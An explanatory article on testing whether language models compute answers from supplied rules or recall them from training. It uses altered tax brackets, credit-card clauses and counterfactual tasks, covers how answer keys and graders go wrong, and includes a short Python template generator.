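# Testing whether AI models reason or recall, using altered versions of real contracts, laws and scientific rules

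## What the test is for, and the ideas it rests on

Testing a language model on altered rules helps show how it reaches correct answers about well-known ones. The tester takes a real contract, statute or scientific law, changes a term so that the correct answer also changes, and asks the question again. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that contain most famous rules and many worked examples of their use. A model may therefore get a correct answer from the rule in front of it or from its training, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone.

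A tax calculation from March 2023 illustrates the difficulty. In the livestream that introduced GPT-4, an OpenAI presenter pasted about sixteen pages of tax code into the model, added seven sentences of facts about a married couple, Alice and Bob, and asked for their total 2018 tax. The couple earned $36,991 and $41,990. A standard deduction of $24,000 leaves taxable income of $54,981. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reproduces the bracket for joint filers, which sets the tax at $5,535 plus 28 percent of taxable income over $36,900. For this couple, the tax is $10,597.68. GPT-4 gave exactly this figure and wrote out its steps.

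Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme recognised the example as their own in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). The facts and the statute both came from SARA, a dataset of 376 tax cases built on nine simplified sections of the US tax code and described in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). Anyone could download SARA from 2020 on, and the file with the facts about Alice and Bob also contained the answer, $10,598. So GPT-4 could have reached its figure by applying the bracket in the pasted text, by remembering the bracket, which dates from the Clinton years, or by remembering the answer.

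The figure was also wrong under actual 2018 law, because SARA's makers had simplified the code by cutting section 1(j), which holds the reduced rates for 2018 to 2025. Blair-Stanek and colleagues restored that section, changed nothing else, and asked GPT-4 again. It answered $6,216.72, the tax that Alice and Bob would really have owed. This is decent evidence that the supplied text affected the answer, but it is weaker than it looks because both sets of rates are real. GPT-4 may have memorized both and used the restored section only to choose which to recall. A rate that Congress never enacted would separate these possibilities better. With 31 percent in place of 28, the tax is $11,140.11, and a model relying on either memorized schedule will get it wrong.

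### Reasoning, recall and the basic terms

Here, reasoning means working out the answer from the terms given. Recall means taking from training something the given terms were supposed to determine, whether that is the final answer or the rule that leads to it. If a model ignores the statute in the prompt and correctly calculates the tax using the 28 percent bracket it learned in training, its answer still counts as recall, because the rate should have come from the statute.

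It is fine for a model to remember how to multiply. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) point out that mathematics problems call for a small set of universal rules that a model learns in training, whereas a tax case also calls for contingent rules, found in the documents that come with the question. Contingent rules could have been different. For example, Congress set one figure in tax law at 28 and later changed it.

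An instrument is a real contract, security, statute or scientific law whose terms determine an outcome once the facts are given. For example, Section 1 of the tax code determines the amount of tax from filing status and taxable income, and Newton's law of gravitation determines the force between two masses from their sizes and the distance between them. A clause that depends on what is "reasonable" fits the definition poorly, because people can agree on all the facts and still dispute the outcome.

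A base item is a test question about the real instrument. A variant is the same question after a deliberate change to the instrument or the facts. The change may affect only names and wording, or it may affect the quantities in the facts or the rule itself. For example, the question about Alice and Bob under the real 2018 code is a base item, and the same question with a 31 percent bracket is a variant.

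Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which that data ends. Only a test published before the cutoff can have leaked into training, but even with a newer test, a model may recall the instrument it asks about, which may be centuries old. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, found that GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, could recall statutes in this way. Federal statutes carry no copyright and appear on many websites, and when GPT-3 saw only the text of SARA's nine sections, it named eight of them by title and number. But it gave no sign of knowing SARA itself. When shown twenty of the cases and asked where they came from, it most often guessed the tax authority's website. Later models show more evidence of contamination. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and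 colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, had models pick out SARA's original wording from among paraphrases, and their contamination estimates range from about a quarter for GPT-4o to about nine tenths for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The logic of the test

A tester gives the model the base item, then the variant, with the new terms stated in full. If the model computes its answers from the terms given, its answer should change to the one that follows from the new terms. If it relies on recall, it should either repeat the old answer or fail in some other way, because the recalled procedure no longer fits.

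With the 31 percent bracket, the correct answer for Alice and Bob is $11,140.11. The recall answer is $10,597.68, which would be correct under the original statute. Giving that answer is strong evidence of recall, because an arithmetic slip is unlikely to produce the old figure to the cent. An answer such as $11,410.11 is much less informative, because the model may have applied the new rate and then swapped two digits.

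One item proves little, so testers run many and compare the results. The variant gap is accuracy on the base items minus accuracy on their variants. Treating a gap as a sign of recall assumes that the change affects the correct answer (a higher top rate would not, because it would leave Alice and Bob's tax the same), that the variant is no harder than the original, and that the model registered the change.

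A simpler test is to remove the statute and see how well the model does without it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 on 100 SARA questions that each had two possible answers. With a bare prompt, accuracy was 71 percent with the statute and 38 percent without it. With ten worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 57 percent whether or not the statute was included. Removing the statute measures what a model can do from memory alone, but it can't show which one determines the answer when the text and the memory disagree. To find that out, the tester has to make them disagree.

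### Where the method came from

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the test. It used eleven pairs of tasks. Each pair had a default task, set under the conditions people normally assume, and a counterfactual task, which changed those conditions but required the same general procedure. One pair was addition in base ten and in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. Another used programs in Python, which counts the items of a list from zero, and in an imaginary language that counts from one but is otherwise identical. A third used chess openings, with the pieces in their normal starting positions and then with the knights and bishops swapped.

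The paper describes a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a "world" *w*, meaning the conditions in force. For addition, *x* is the pair of numbers and *w* includes the base. A new test question usually changes only *x*, so it guards against a model that has memorised particular questions but not against one whose procedure works only in base ten. A counterfactual task changes *w*. Wu and colleagues argue that if the default and counterfactual versions are about equally hard, a drop in accuracy on the counterfactual version comes from overfitting to the default, meaning that the model's skill holds only under familiar conditions.

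They also saw that a model might fail because it didn't understand the altered condition. So they gave each pair a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the change. For base nine, the model had to give the next whole number after a given one. The number after 8 is 10, so a model that answers 9 has missed the instruction.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models they tested. When prompted to think step by step, it got the following results on five of the pairs.

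| Task | What changed | Default form (%) | Altered form (%) | Check under the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine for base ten | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The rule for the number on the cards | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
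| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The most striking result is in chess, where GPT-4 could always say where the pieces now stood, but its accuracy in judging whether openings were legal was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In arithmetic, a 10 percent failure rate on the check cannot account for a 61 percent failure rate on the sums. The small gap in logical deduction may overstate the model's ability to reason because, as the paper points out, if the alteration only replaces "dogs" with "headphones" in a familiar problem, a model can switch the words back and solve the problem it knows.

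GPT-4 also did better in bases eight and sixteen (60.2 and 74.0 percent), which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven (38.6 and 56.5 percent), which hardly anyone uses, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. This looks like an effect of the training text. But putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised base-nine accuracy from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. The model evidently had most of the ability already and didn't show it without the examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist along a continuum, a slightly less stark contrast than their title suggests.

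OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long since replaced the four models, so the 38.6 percent figure does not describe present systems. The test design is still in use, and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) applies the addition prompt to newer open models. One of its examples is 66 + 50 in base seven, where the right answer is 146 and ordinary base-ten addition would give 116. A response printed in the paper converts both numbers to base ten, adds 48 and 35, and converts 83 back to base seven. Although the response works through base ten, the supplied base governs every step, so it counts as reasoning by the definition above.

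Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the rules of a programming language in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a formal rulebook in which, for instance, the plus sign means subtraction, so that 2 + 2 is 0, and asked what a program would do. Across eleven models, accuracy of up to 90 percent under the ordinary rules fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. That range covers altered meanings but also more complicated programs, which are hard under any rules. More usefully, they also tested a second kind of alteration, replacing the familiar symbols with letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. Unlike a swapped plus sign, these letters have no familiar meaning to compete with the new one. A model that handles the letters but fails on the swapped plus sign is being misled specifically by what it remembers. If it fails on both,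 it may simply have trouble following unfamiliar rules.

### Why the difference matters in practice

People seldom need help with the standard case. A lender who has handled a thousand ordinary loans wants a second reader for the unusual one, which may differ only in a small term. Interest at 6 percent on $10 million over 90 days is $150,000 if the contract counts a year as 360 days and $147,945 if it counts 365. A model that uses the convention it has seen most often will be right on nearly every loan but wrong on the one the lender asked about. Blair-Stanek and colleagues count applying an unfamiliar statute to given facts among a lawyer's most basic skills. A scientist who asks what would follow if a force fell off with the cube of distance needs the consequences of that law, not the textbook result for the inverse square.

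Legislatures also create variants of rules when they amend laws. From 2018 to 2024, a couple who itemised could deduct at most $10,000 of state and local taxes on a federal return. For 2025 the cap is $40,000, and it shrinks only for incomes above $500,000. A couple with an income of $200,000 and $30,000 of such taxes can now deduct all $30,000, but a model that applied the memorised old cap would allow only $10,000.

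Models may also use a familiar method when the instructions require a different one. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) found in *TaxCalcBench* that models often calculated income tax by applying percentages to brackets, as most explanations describe, although the official instructions require a printed table for taxable incomes under $100,000. The table gives a single amount for all taxable incomes between $26,000 and $26,050, so the two methods differ by a few dollars. When the graders allowed an error of $5 per line, the share of correct returns rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, a sign that models were using the brackets instead of the table.

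Newer models still make consequential mistakes. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on tax returns for 2025. GPT-6 got every line right on 38 percent of them, and on 66 percent when it could search the web. Without search, the model may have relied on remembered rules instead of current ones, but Han and colleagues did not test that explanation. A return can also go wrong through a slip in a chain of calculations, which can be thirty steps long.

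## Choosing what to change and computing the right answer

The minimum payment on a credit card takes two or three steps to compute, so it is easier to alter than a tax return, which can take thirty. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause from a real card agreement that sets the payment at 2 percent of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any amount past due and any amount over the credit limit. A cardholder who owes less than $15 in total pays the whole balance.

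Suppose a cardholder owes $600, with nothing past due or over the credit limit. Two percent of $600 is $12, so the minimum payment is $15. The clause and a question asking for the payment form the base item, which a tester can change in four ways.

### Four kinds of change

A surface variant changes names or wording but leaves the answer the same. The tester might rename the bank and replace "whichever is greater" with "the larger of". A number variant changes a quantity in the facts and keeps the rule, so a balance of $1,000 makes the payment $20. A rule variant changes the rule itself. If the clause reads "whichever is lesser", the payment on $600 is $12. An invented instrument has no real original. For example, a made-up card could charge $4 for every full $100 of balance, less $1 for each week since the last purchase. After three weeks, the payment on $600 would be $21.

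| Kind of change | The card question | What recall predicts | What computation predicts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface variant | New bank name, reworded clause, $600 balance | $15 from a remembered rule; possibly an error if the model knows only the original wording | $15 | Whether the rule came from the text or from memory |
| Number variant | Original clause, $1,000 balance | $15 from a remembered answer; $20 from a remembered rule | $20 | Whether the rule came from the text or from memory |
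| Rule variant | "Whichever is lesser", $600 balance | $15 | $12 | Why a model gives a wrong answer other than $15 |
| Invented instrument | Made-up card, $600 balance, three weeks | No particular answer | $21 | Whether memory would override the text if the two disagreed |

Number variants show when a model is recalling an answer but not when it is recalling a rule. A model that has learned "2 percent or $15, whichever is greater" from many card agreements can get every surface and number variant right without using the clause in the prompt.

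Surface and number variants are still useful against leaked test questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both on school mathematics problems. They picked problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning, so it might have worked out the answer internally or memorised it. Then they changed one number or paraphrased the problem. In English, their largest model gave the old answer to 32 percent of the number variants when it had to answer at once, and to 20 percent when it could reason first. On the paraphrases it was right 81 percent of the time without reasoning and 99 percent with it. These figures are higher than a single try would give, because the model had ten tries at each problem. The model had probably memorised some answers, but it was working out most of them.

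A rule variant can fail if the new rule is also a real one. Raising the $15 to $25 might reproduce another bank's clause, which a model could recall to get the right answer, just as GPT-4 might have recalled the real 2018 tax rates. Changing "greater" to "lesser" is safer, because a bank has little reason to write such a clause. A tester can also search for the altered clause in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's database of card agreements, where Hiray and colleagues got most of theirs.

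Invented instruments avoid this problem if their rules are new, not just their numbers. A model can answer "3 percent or $20, whichever is greater" with the procedure it used for the old clause, because only the numbers have changed. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, which starts from made-up facts, rules and priorities written in a formal language. One program translates these into English for the prompt, and another works out their consequences for the answer key, so the key never depends on how the English is interpreted.

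An invented instrument has no base item, so it has no variant gap. It is mainly useful as a comparison, like the rare letters that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested alongside the swapped plus sign. If a model handles the made-up card but fails on the altered wording "whichever is lesser", memory is probably the cause.

### Making the two answers differ

For a balance *B*, the original clause gives the larger of 0.02*B* and 15, and the rule variant gives the smaller. Both give $15 when the balance is $750, so a question about that balance cannot show whether a model applied the variant or recalled the original. Every item in the test must have a recall answer that differs from the correct one.

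A program or language model that makes the changes can easily leave the right answer the same. When Liu and colleagues had another model check their number variants, about 10 percent had the same answer as before. On those items, the old answer is still correct. Their model gave the old answer after reasoning in 20 percent of cases, so perhaps half of those cases had nothing to do with memory.

The correct answer and the recall answer must also differ by more than the grader's tolerance. Hiray and colleagues report their results twice, allowing errors of 0.2 percent and of 5 percent. At 5 percent, every balance between about $714 and $788 is useless for the card test, because the grader would accept the recall answer. LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, accepts a tax figure within about 10 percent of the correct answer, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. Under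 that scorer, changing Alice and Bob's bracket from 28 to 31 percent would not expose recall, because the recall answer is less than 5 percent below the correct one and would pass.

A model that answers $15 to the $600 question may be recalling that answer, or it may be copying the only dollar amount in the clause. Asking about a second balance distinguishes the two.

| Balance | Correct answer ("lesser") | Recall answer ("greater") | Answer from copying the $15 |
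|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $12 | $15 | $15 |
| $750 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $1,000 | $15 | $20 | $15 |

At $1,000, a model that applies the remembered rule answers $20. That figure appears nowhere in the prompt, so it is much better evidence of recall than an answer of $15 at $600. But a model that just copies the $15 from the prompt gets the $1,000 question right by luck, so a test should use both small and large balances.

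### Counting recall answers separately

Two models might each get 95 of 100 base items right and 70 of the 100 rule variants, a variant gap of 25 points. One gives the recall answer in 28 of its 30 mistakes on the variants, and the other in only 2. The first is clearly falling back on the original clause. The second has some other problem, perhaps with arithmetic or the unusual wording. The gap is the same in both cases, so a tester should count recall answers and other wrong answers separately.

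Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, scored an early test of this kind in the same way. They took passages that answered a factual question and replaced the answer. For instance, they changed a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 so that it named Taiwan instead. A model that still answers "Germany" has ignored the passage. They sorted the answers into original, substitute and other, and computed what they called the memorization ratio:

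*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

Here *p* is the share of questions that received each kind of answer. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100 and the substitute to 60, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25 percent. Models that Longpre and colleagues trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time, and those trained on a more general set of questions did so up to 20 percent of the time. These models were small by present standards, so the scoring method is more useful today than the figures.

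The ratio leaves out the "other" answers, which can make it misleading. With 3 original answers, 1 substitute and 96 others, it is 75 percent, although the model showed hardly any recall and got most questions wrong in other ways. Publishing all three shares is better, but some recall will still be counted as "other". A model that answers $25 to the card question may be remembering a different bank's minimum, and the tester won't know unless someone checks.

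Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. The card example needs the same precaution. Suppose a model always takes 2 percent of the balance and ignores the $15. At $600 it answers $12 to both the base item, where that is wrong, and the rule variant, where it is right. If only the variant were scored, the model would appear to have read the rule carefully.

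One remedy is to give credit only when the model gets both questions in a pair right. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) uses this method for short policies about actions such as releasing a payment. The two policies in a pair differ in one clause and come with the same list of possible actions. A model trained on such pairs got both questions right in 98.7 percent of 150 new pairs, compared with 30 percent for the baseline. The rules were synthetic, so the result is mainly about whether training can teach a model to notice a changed clause. The paper also describes a stricter control, not yet run, that would change the rule while keeping the facts and options fixed, then compare the results with those for a deleted rule and a shuffled one.

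### Templates and executable keys

A tester could write a hundred card questions by hand, but it is quicker and safer to write one template and let a program fill it in. A template has variables, a range of allowed values for each, and constraints that the values must satisfy together. For the card, the variables are the balance and the word "greater" or "lesser". The balance can be any multiple of $50 from $100 to $2,000, which keeps every answer a whole number of dollars. The constraint is that the correct answer and the recall answer differ by at least $1. This short Python program makes a base item and its rule variant, with a key for each:

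```python
import random

PERCENT, DOLLARS = 2, 15
PICK = {"greater": max, "lesser": min}

def payment(balance, word):
    return PICK[word](balance * PERCENT / 100, DOLLARS)

def question(balance, word):
    return (f"The minimum payment is {PERCENT}% of the balance or "
            f"${DOLLARS}, whichever is {word}. The balance is "
            f"${balance:,}. What is the minimum payment?")

def make_pair():
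    while True:
        balance = random.randrange(100, 2050, 50)
        recall = payment(balance, "greater")
        key = payment(balance, "lesser")
        if abs(key - recall) >= 1:
            return (question(balance, "greater"), recall,
                    question(balance, "lesser"), key)
```

The program rejects $750 and keeps the other 38 balances. It also stores the recall answer, which is the correct answer to the base item, so the grader can count recall answers without extra work.

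The program's most important feature is that it produces both the text and the answer key from the same word. If the tester edited the clause by hand and forgot to change the code, the clause would contain "lesser" but the key for $600 would still be $15. A model that followed the clause and answered $12 would lose the point, while a model that repeated the old rule would gain it. The test would then reward recall instead of reasoning, and the scores would still look normal.

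The reverse mistake is to change the code but leave some of the old rule in the text. This is a danger with real documents, which often depend on a term in several places. For example, the sentence about balances under $15 makes sense in the original agreement, because nobody should have to pay $15 on a debt of $10. But under the "lesser" rule, a cardholder who owes $14 must pay all $14, while one who owes $16 must pay only 32 cents. A model might reasonably take the whole clause for a misprint. The tester should delete the sentence or, as the program does, leave it out of the prompt and avoid tiny balances.

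In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 school mathematics problems, and their checks carry over well to rule variants. They confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template, that those values satisfied the constraints, and that putting them back gave the original answer. (For the card, this means putting in $600 and "greater" and checking that the program returns 15.) They read ten random examples from each template. They also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the question was faulty. That last check needs some care with rule variants. If every model answers $15 when the key gives $12, the key may be wrong, or every model may be relying on recall. Somebody has to read the clause to find out, and deleting the item automatically could remove the best evidence in the test.

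*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to engineering, where the rules are harder to code. Each of its 150 templates draws values such as flow rates or loads, draws again if the result is physically impossible, and then generates the question and the worked solution from the same calculation. A new value can change which equation applies, much as crossing $750 changes which half of the card clause applies.

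An error in a template appears in every question made from it, so Gull and colleagues checked theirs unusually thoroughly. A program tested 500 examples from each of the 150 templates for arithmetic errors, and every template passed. Three language models then reviewed the code and passed 147 templates after some revisions. Human experts reviewed those 147 next, and in the first round 15 were rejected by most of the experts assigned to them. The experts solved an example from each template by hand before seeing the official solution, and they caught all the deliberately broken templates included in their reviews. They approved everything after six rounds. If about a tenth of the templates that pass an automated review are still unacceptable, a tester who relies on automated review alone should expect some bad answer keys.

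### How answer keys go wrong

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, published in November 2026, audits nine public tests in which models apply written policies to cases. One of its clearest examples comes from DeonticBench, which supplies programs meant to encode each statute and the facts of each case. A married couple has a taxable income of $42,876, which puts them in the same 28 percent bracket as Alice and Bob. But for the higher brackets, the program checks the upper limit and not the lower one. The couple's income is below all the upper limits, so the program applies three brackets and derives three different taxes.

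| Bracket | Incomes it should cover | What the program computes | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | $36,900 to $89,150 | 5,535 + 0.28 × (42,876 − 36,900) | $7,208 |
| 31% | $89,150 to $140,000 | 20,165 + 0.31 × (42,876 − 89,150) | $5,820 |
| 36% | $140,000 to $250,000 | 35,928.50 + 0.36 × (42,876 − 140,000) | $964 |

The test question asked whether the couple owed $7,208. The program could derive that figure, so it correctly answered yes, and nobody had a reason to look further. But it would also wrongly answer yes if asked whether they owed $5,820, a fault that would matter as soon as a tester used the program to make new questions.

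Another DeonticBench program contains two errors that cancel. Alice supports her father, Bob, and the statute allows $2,000 for each of them, for a total of $4,000. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, which gives the same total. Suppose a tester alters the statute so that taxpayers no longer get an allowance for themselves. The correct total falls to $2,000, but the program still returns $4,000. The usual check, whether a program reproduces the published answer to the base item, can therefore miss errors that produce a wrong key for a variant. The only reliable protection is to work out some of the variants by hand.

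Sometimes the answer key is wrong from the start. In the tax part of RuleArena, a test built on real forms, on one line the taxpayer must subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that makes the keys leaves out the zero rule, so in one case it computes a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owes $703. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 keys. The auditors then regraded three models' existing answers, and all three scored higher. Gemma 4 31B went from 195 accepted answers to 220, and Haiku 5.5 from 209 to 224, which narrowed the gap between them from 14 answers to 4.

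Suppose a tester takes correct answer keys for the base questions from a published source but computes the variant keys with a faulty program. If 27 of 300 variant keys are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly will score 9 points lower on the variants than on the base questions. The tester could easily mistake that gap for evidence of recall.

Running the same program a second time does not protect against errors in it. The auditors reran the code behind OpenExempt, a test on bankruptcy law, and it reproduced every published value, including the inconsistent ones. A second program helps only if somebody writes it independently, working from the text of the rule.

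The grader can also be wrong when the answer key is correct. LegalBench's scorer for tax amounts deletes the decimal point before reading the number, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejects every answer when the correct tax is zero. When the auditors fixed both problems, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. Testing the scorer on a few correct answers, with and without cents, would have exposed this in minutes.

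### When the evidence is missing

LegalBench has a further defect that is especially harmful in a test of recall. One item asks whether Alice, a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056 under section 1(b) of the tax code. The prompt includes the opening of section 1(b), which imposes a tax "determined in accordance with the following", but stops before the rates. The answer is yes, because the tax under the full statute is $17,544 plus 31 percent of income over $76,400. A model can calculate this only if it already knows the rates, so the item rewards memory even though it looks like a test of reading a statute. If a tester changed the rate in the full statute and cut the text in the same place, a model could get the variant right only by guessing.

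This can happen in any test that shows the model an extract from a long document. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, looked for it systematically in his own test of 470 items. Each item pairs a question with an extract from a real venture-financing filing, such as a company's certificate of incorporation. Alam wrote each answer after reading the whole filing and saved a supporting quotation with it, but the model sees only the extract, which he calls the window.

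The audit checked whether each quotation appeared in the source document and in the window. It flagged 36 items. In 31 the quotation was outside the window, in 2 it was missing from the source, and in 3 it was missing from both. Alam then sorted the 36 by cause. In 17, the evidence was absent. In another 17, the window held every number needed, but the answer had to be calculated. These were all questions about what percentage of a company someone owned, and the saved "quotation" was Alam's own calculation, so it wasn't in the filing. He couldn't trace the source of the last 2 answers, although the window contained enough to answer the questions.

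An altered-rule test needs calculated items like those 17. A tester who threw out everything the audit flagged would lose them and, in Alam's test, most of the arithmetic. He recommends separating items with missing evidence from those with calculated answers before deciding what to do. For a calculated answer, the tester can save each number used in the calculation and check that all of them are in the window.

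Alam originally wanted to know whether models give the same answer each time. He put every question 20 times to each of twelve model configurations and called an answer unstable if the 20 replies were not all the same. Flagged items were unstable 25.5 percent of the time, against 8.7 percent for the items he kept for analysis. To test whether the missing evidence caused the difference, he predicted in advance that moving the window to include it would bring instability below 16.1 percent, then tried it on the 10 items that could be repaired this way. Instability fell only from 26.7 to 20.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

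The prediction failed, and Alam withdrew the claim that missing evidence causes the instability. Ten items are too few to show that better extracts never help. The flagged items were also harder in general, which may explain much of the difference. A model can recall the same answer twenty times in a row, so an item without its evidence is still defective even if models answer it the same way every time.

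An early version of the audit looked up documents under the wrong names and never opened the sources for 150 of the 470 items. It also rejected 8 good quotations because they contained an ellipsis or a bracketed insertion. Alam found these bugs by examining the rejections one by one. He now advises testing the checker on items known to be good and reporting how many items it could not check, which in his case was 49. For a rule variant, the audit must also confirm that the window contains the altered clause and does not contain a second copy of the original.

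### Reaching every branch

A contract with many conditions needs a larger program than the card does, and a larger program has more places where an error can go unnoticed. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, built one for four real commercial agreements covering health insurance, energy supply, freight and municipal fees. Lawyers and other specialists settled what each clause meant, and the logic was then written as ordinary deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. Given the facts of a shipment or an insurance claim, this reference engine returns what the contract requires.

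Sójka and Kowalczyk were testing a system that also turns contracts into code, so they developed the reference engine independently of it. Otherwise, a single misreading could have led both to the same wrong answer. They then generated 400 events, 100 for each agreement, by varying the details of real transactions until the events covered every branch of the logic and every price bracket. The freight agreement alone has 76 branches and brackets. Coverage mattered a great deal there, since GPT-5.2 with a medium amount of reasoning was right on 46 percent of the freight events, compared with 99 percent of events under the energy contract, which has only one path.

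The card also shows why coverage matters for the key. Under the "lesser" rule, a careless programmer might write code that returns only 2 percent of the balance. That code would give the correct key for every balance up to $750. A tester who tried only small balances would miss the error and then mark correct answers wrong for every balance above $750. To check the code, the tester needs a balance below $750, one above it, and $750 itself, which is useless for testing a model but should give the same result under both halves of the clause.

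The system Sójka and Kowalczyk tested also checks price brackets when it loads a contract. It rejects brackets that overlap and warns of any gap that has no default value. This check would have caught the DeonticBench program that gave three different tax amounts for one couple. It takes only a few lines of code and should run again after every rule change, because moving the edge of one bracket without adjusting its neighbour creates an overlap or a gap.

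Sójka and Kowalczyk had to code the reference logic for every agreement by hand, and they say this work limited how many kinds of contract they could test. Their events also under-represent the oddities of real business, such as malformed records and rare sequences of amendments. Coding every branch does not settle what a vague clause means, so the lawyers have to agree that a correct answer exists before the program can return it.

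## Keeping the variant as hard and as clear as the original

Even with a correct answer key, the comparison can be unfair. Suppose a tester changes the card clause to "2.35 percent of the balance or $15, whichever is lesser" and asks about a balance of $617 instead of $600. To find the new payment of $14.50, the model has to multiply 617 by 0.0235, whereas the base item needed only 2 percent of $600. If accuracy falls, the model may be recalling the old clause or making an arithmetic error. The drop is evidence of recall only if the variant is otherwise equal to the base item.

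| What may differ | Example on the card | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harder arithmetic | 2.35 percent of $617 replaces 2 percent of $600 | Draw the numbers for both questions from the same range |
| More steps | The new clause adds $1 for each day a payment is late | Have the answer program count the steps, and compare questions with equal counts |
| Odd or impossible values | The minimum payment exceeds the whole debt | Write limits into the template |
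| Ambiguous wording | "The lesser of $15 and 2 percent of the balance plus any amount past due" | Have people answer from the text alone, and reword it if they disagree |
| A change that looks like a typing error | "Whichever is lesser" in a bank's own agreement | Add a notice that the terms may differ from real ones |
| Lost context | A "balance" that could be money owed or money held | Ask a comprehension question |

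The clause about amounts past due can be read two ways. With a balance of $600 and $10 past due, the payment is $15 if the $10 is part of the comparison and $22 if the cardholder adds it afterwards. Some of these problems have already affected published tests. Critics of GSM-Symbolic point out that its numbers are larger than the original's, and masking company names in financial documents can remove information needed to answer a question.

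A notice might read: "These terms may differ from those of any real card. Apply them as written." The notice has to appear with the base item as well, or the two prompts will differ in more than the rule. Adding it means the test measures whether a model can follow an unusual clause when warned, rather than whether it does so unprompted. The unprompted test is closer to ordinary use, because real contracts carry no such warning, but both versions are worth running.

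For the comprehension question, the tester could ask whether the clause selects $12 or $15 when those are the two candidate amounts. The correct answer has to differ between the original and altered clauses, as it did when Wu and colleagues asked for the next number in base nine. A model that passes has registered the change, but the rest of the variant may still be harder than the original.

Difficulty can't always be matched exactly. Wu and colleagues admit that base eleven is arguably harder than base ten because it has an extra digit, and that base nine is arguably harder because its sums have more digits on average. They doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. They also describe a subtler case, in which a model has to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Musicians often find the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that does the same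 finds the variant harder than the original because it needs an extra step. But Wu and colleagues note that this detour may be a sign of overfitting, because a model that had learned the melody as a pattern of intervals could find the note directly in either key.

The tax example has a similar asymmetry. A model that has memorized the original 28 percent bracket can skip reading it, but it has to find the variant's 31 percent bracket in the statute. The tester should keep this extra work because it arises only from the model's memory of the original. Any awkward multiplication should be removed because it makes the problem harder for every solver, regardless of what they remember.

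### Matching whole documents

Matching a variant to its original is much harder when the text is a whole document whose names, dates and totals depend on one another. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made matched variants of 100 texts on well-known subjects, mostly Wikipedia introductions. They marked the names, dates and numbers in each text and wrote rules for replacing them. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures must also add up. Events keep their order, and new numbers come from an interval around the real ones, so that lifespans, for example, stay realistic. A program then finds numbers that satisfy all the rules.

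Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, questions and invented names. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking the drafts and found that almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction. Each text has twelve questions and ten fictitious versions, so the 1,200 questions about real subjects have 12,000 invented counterparts, which are surface and number variants.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The gap ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma 4 26B to 5.3 for OLMo 3 7B Think. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. On questions that required reasoning and had a different answer in the fictitious version, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

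When a model failed one of these reasoning questions, it gave the real-world answer, a sign of recall, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. Tighidet and colleagues suspected that the invented names might have removed a cue for recall, so they restored the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between 2.0 and 3.2 percent in the four models they tried.

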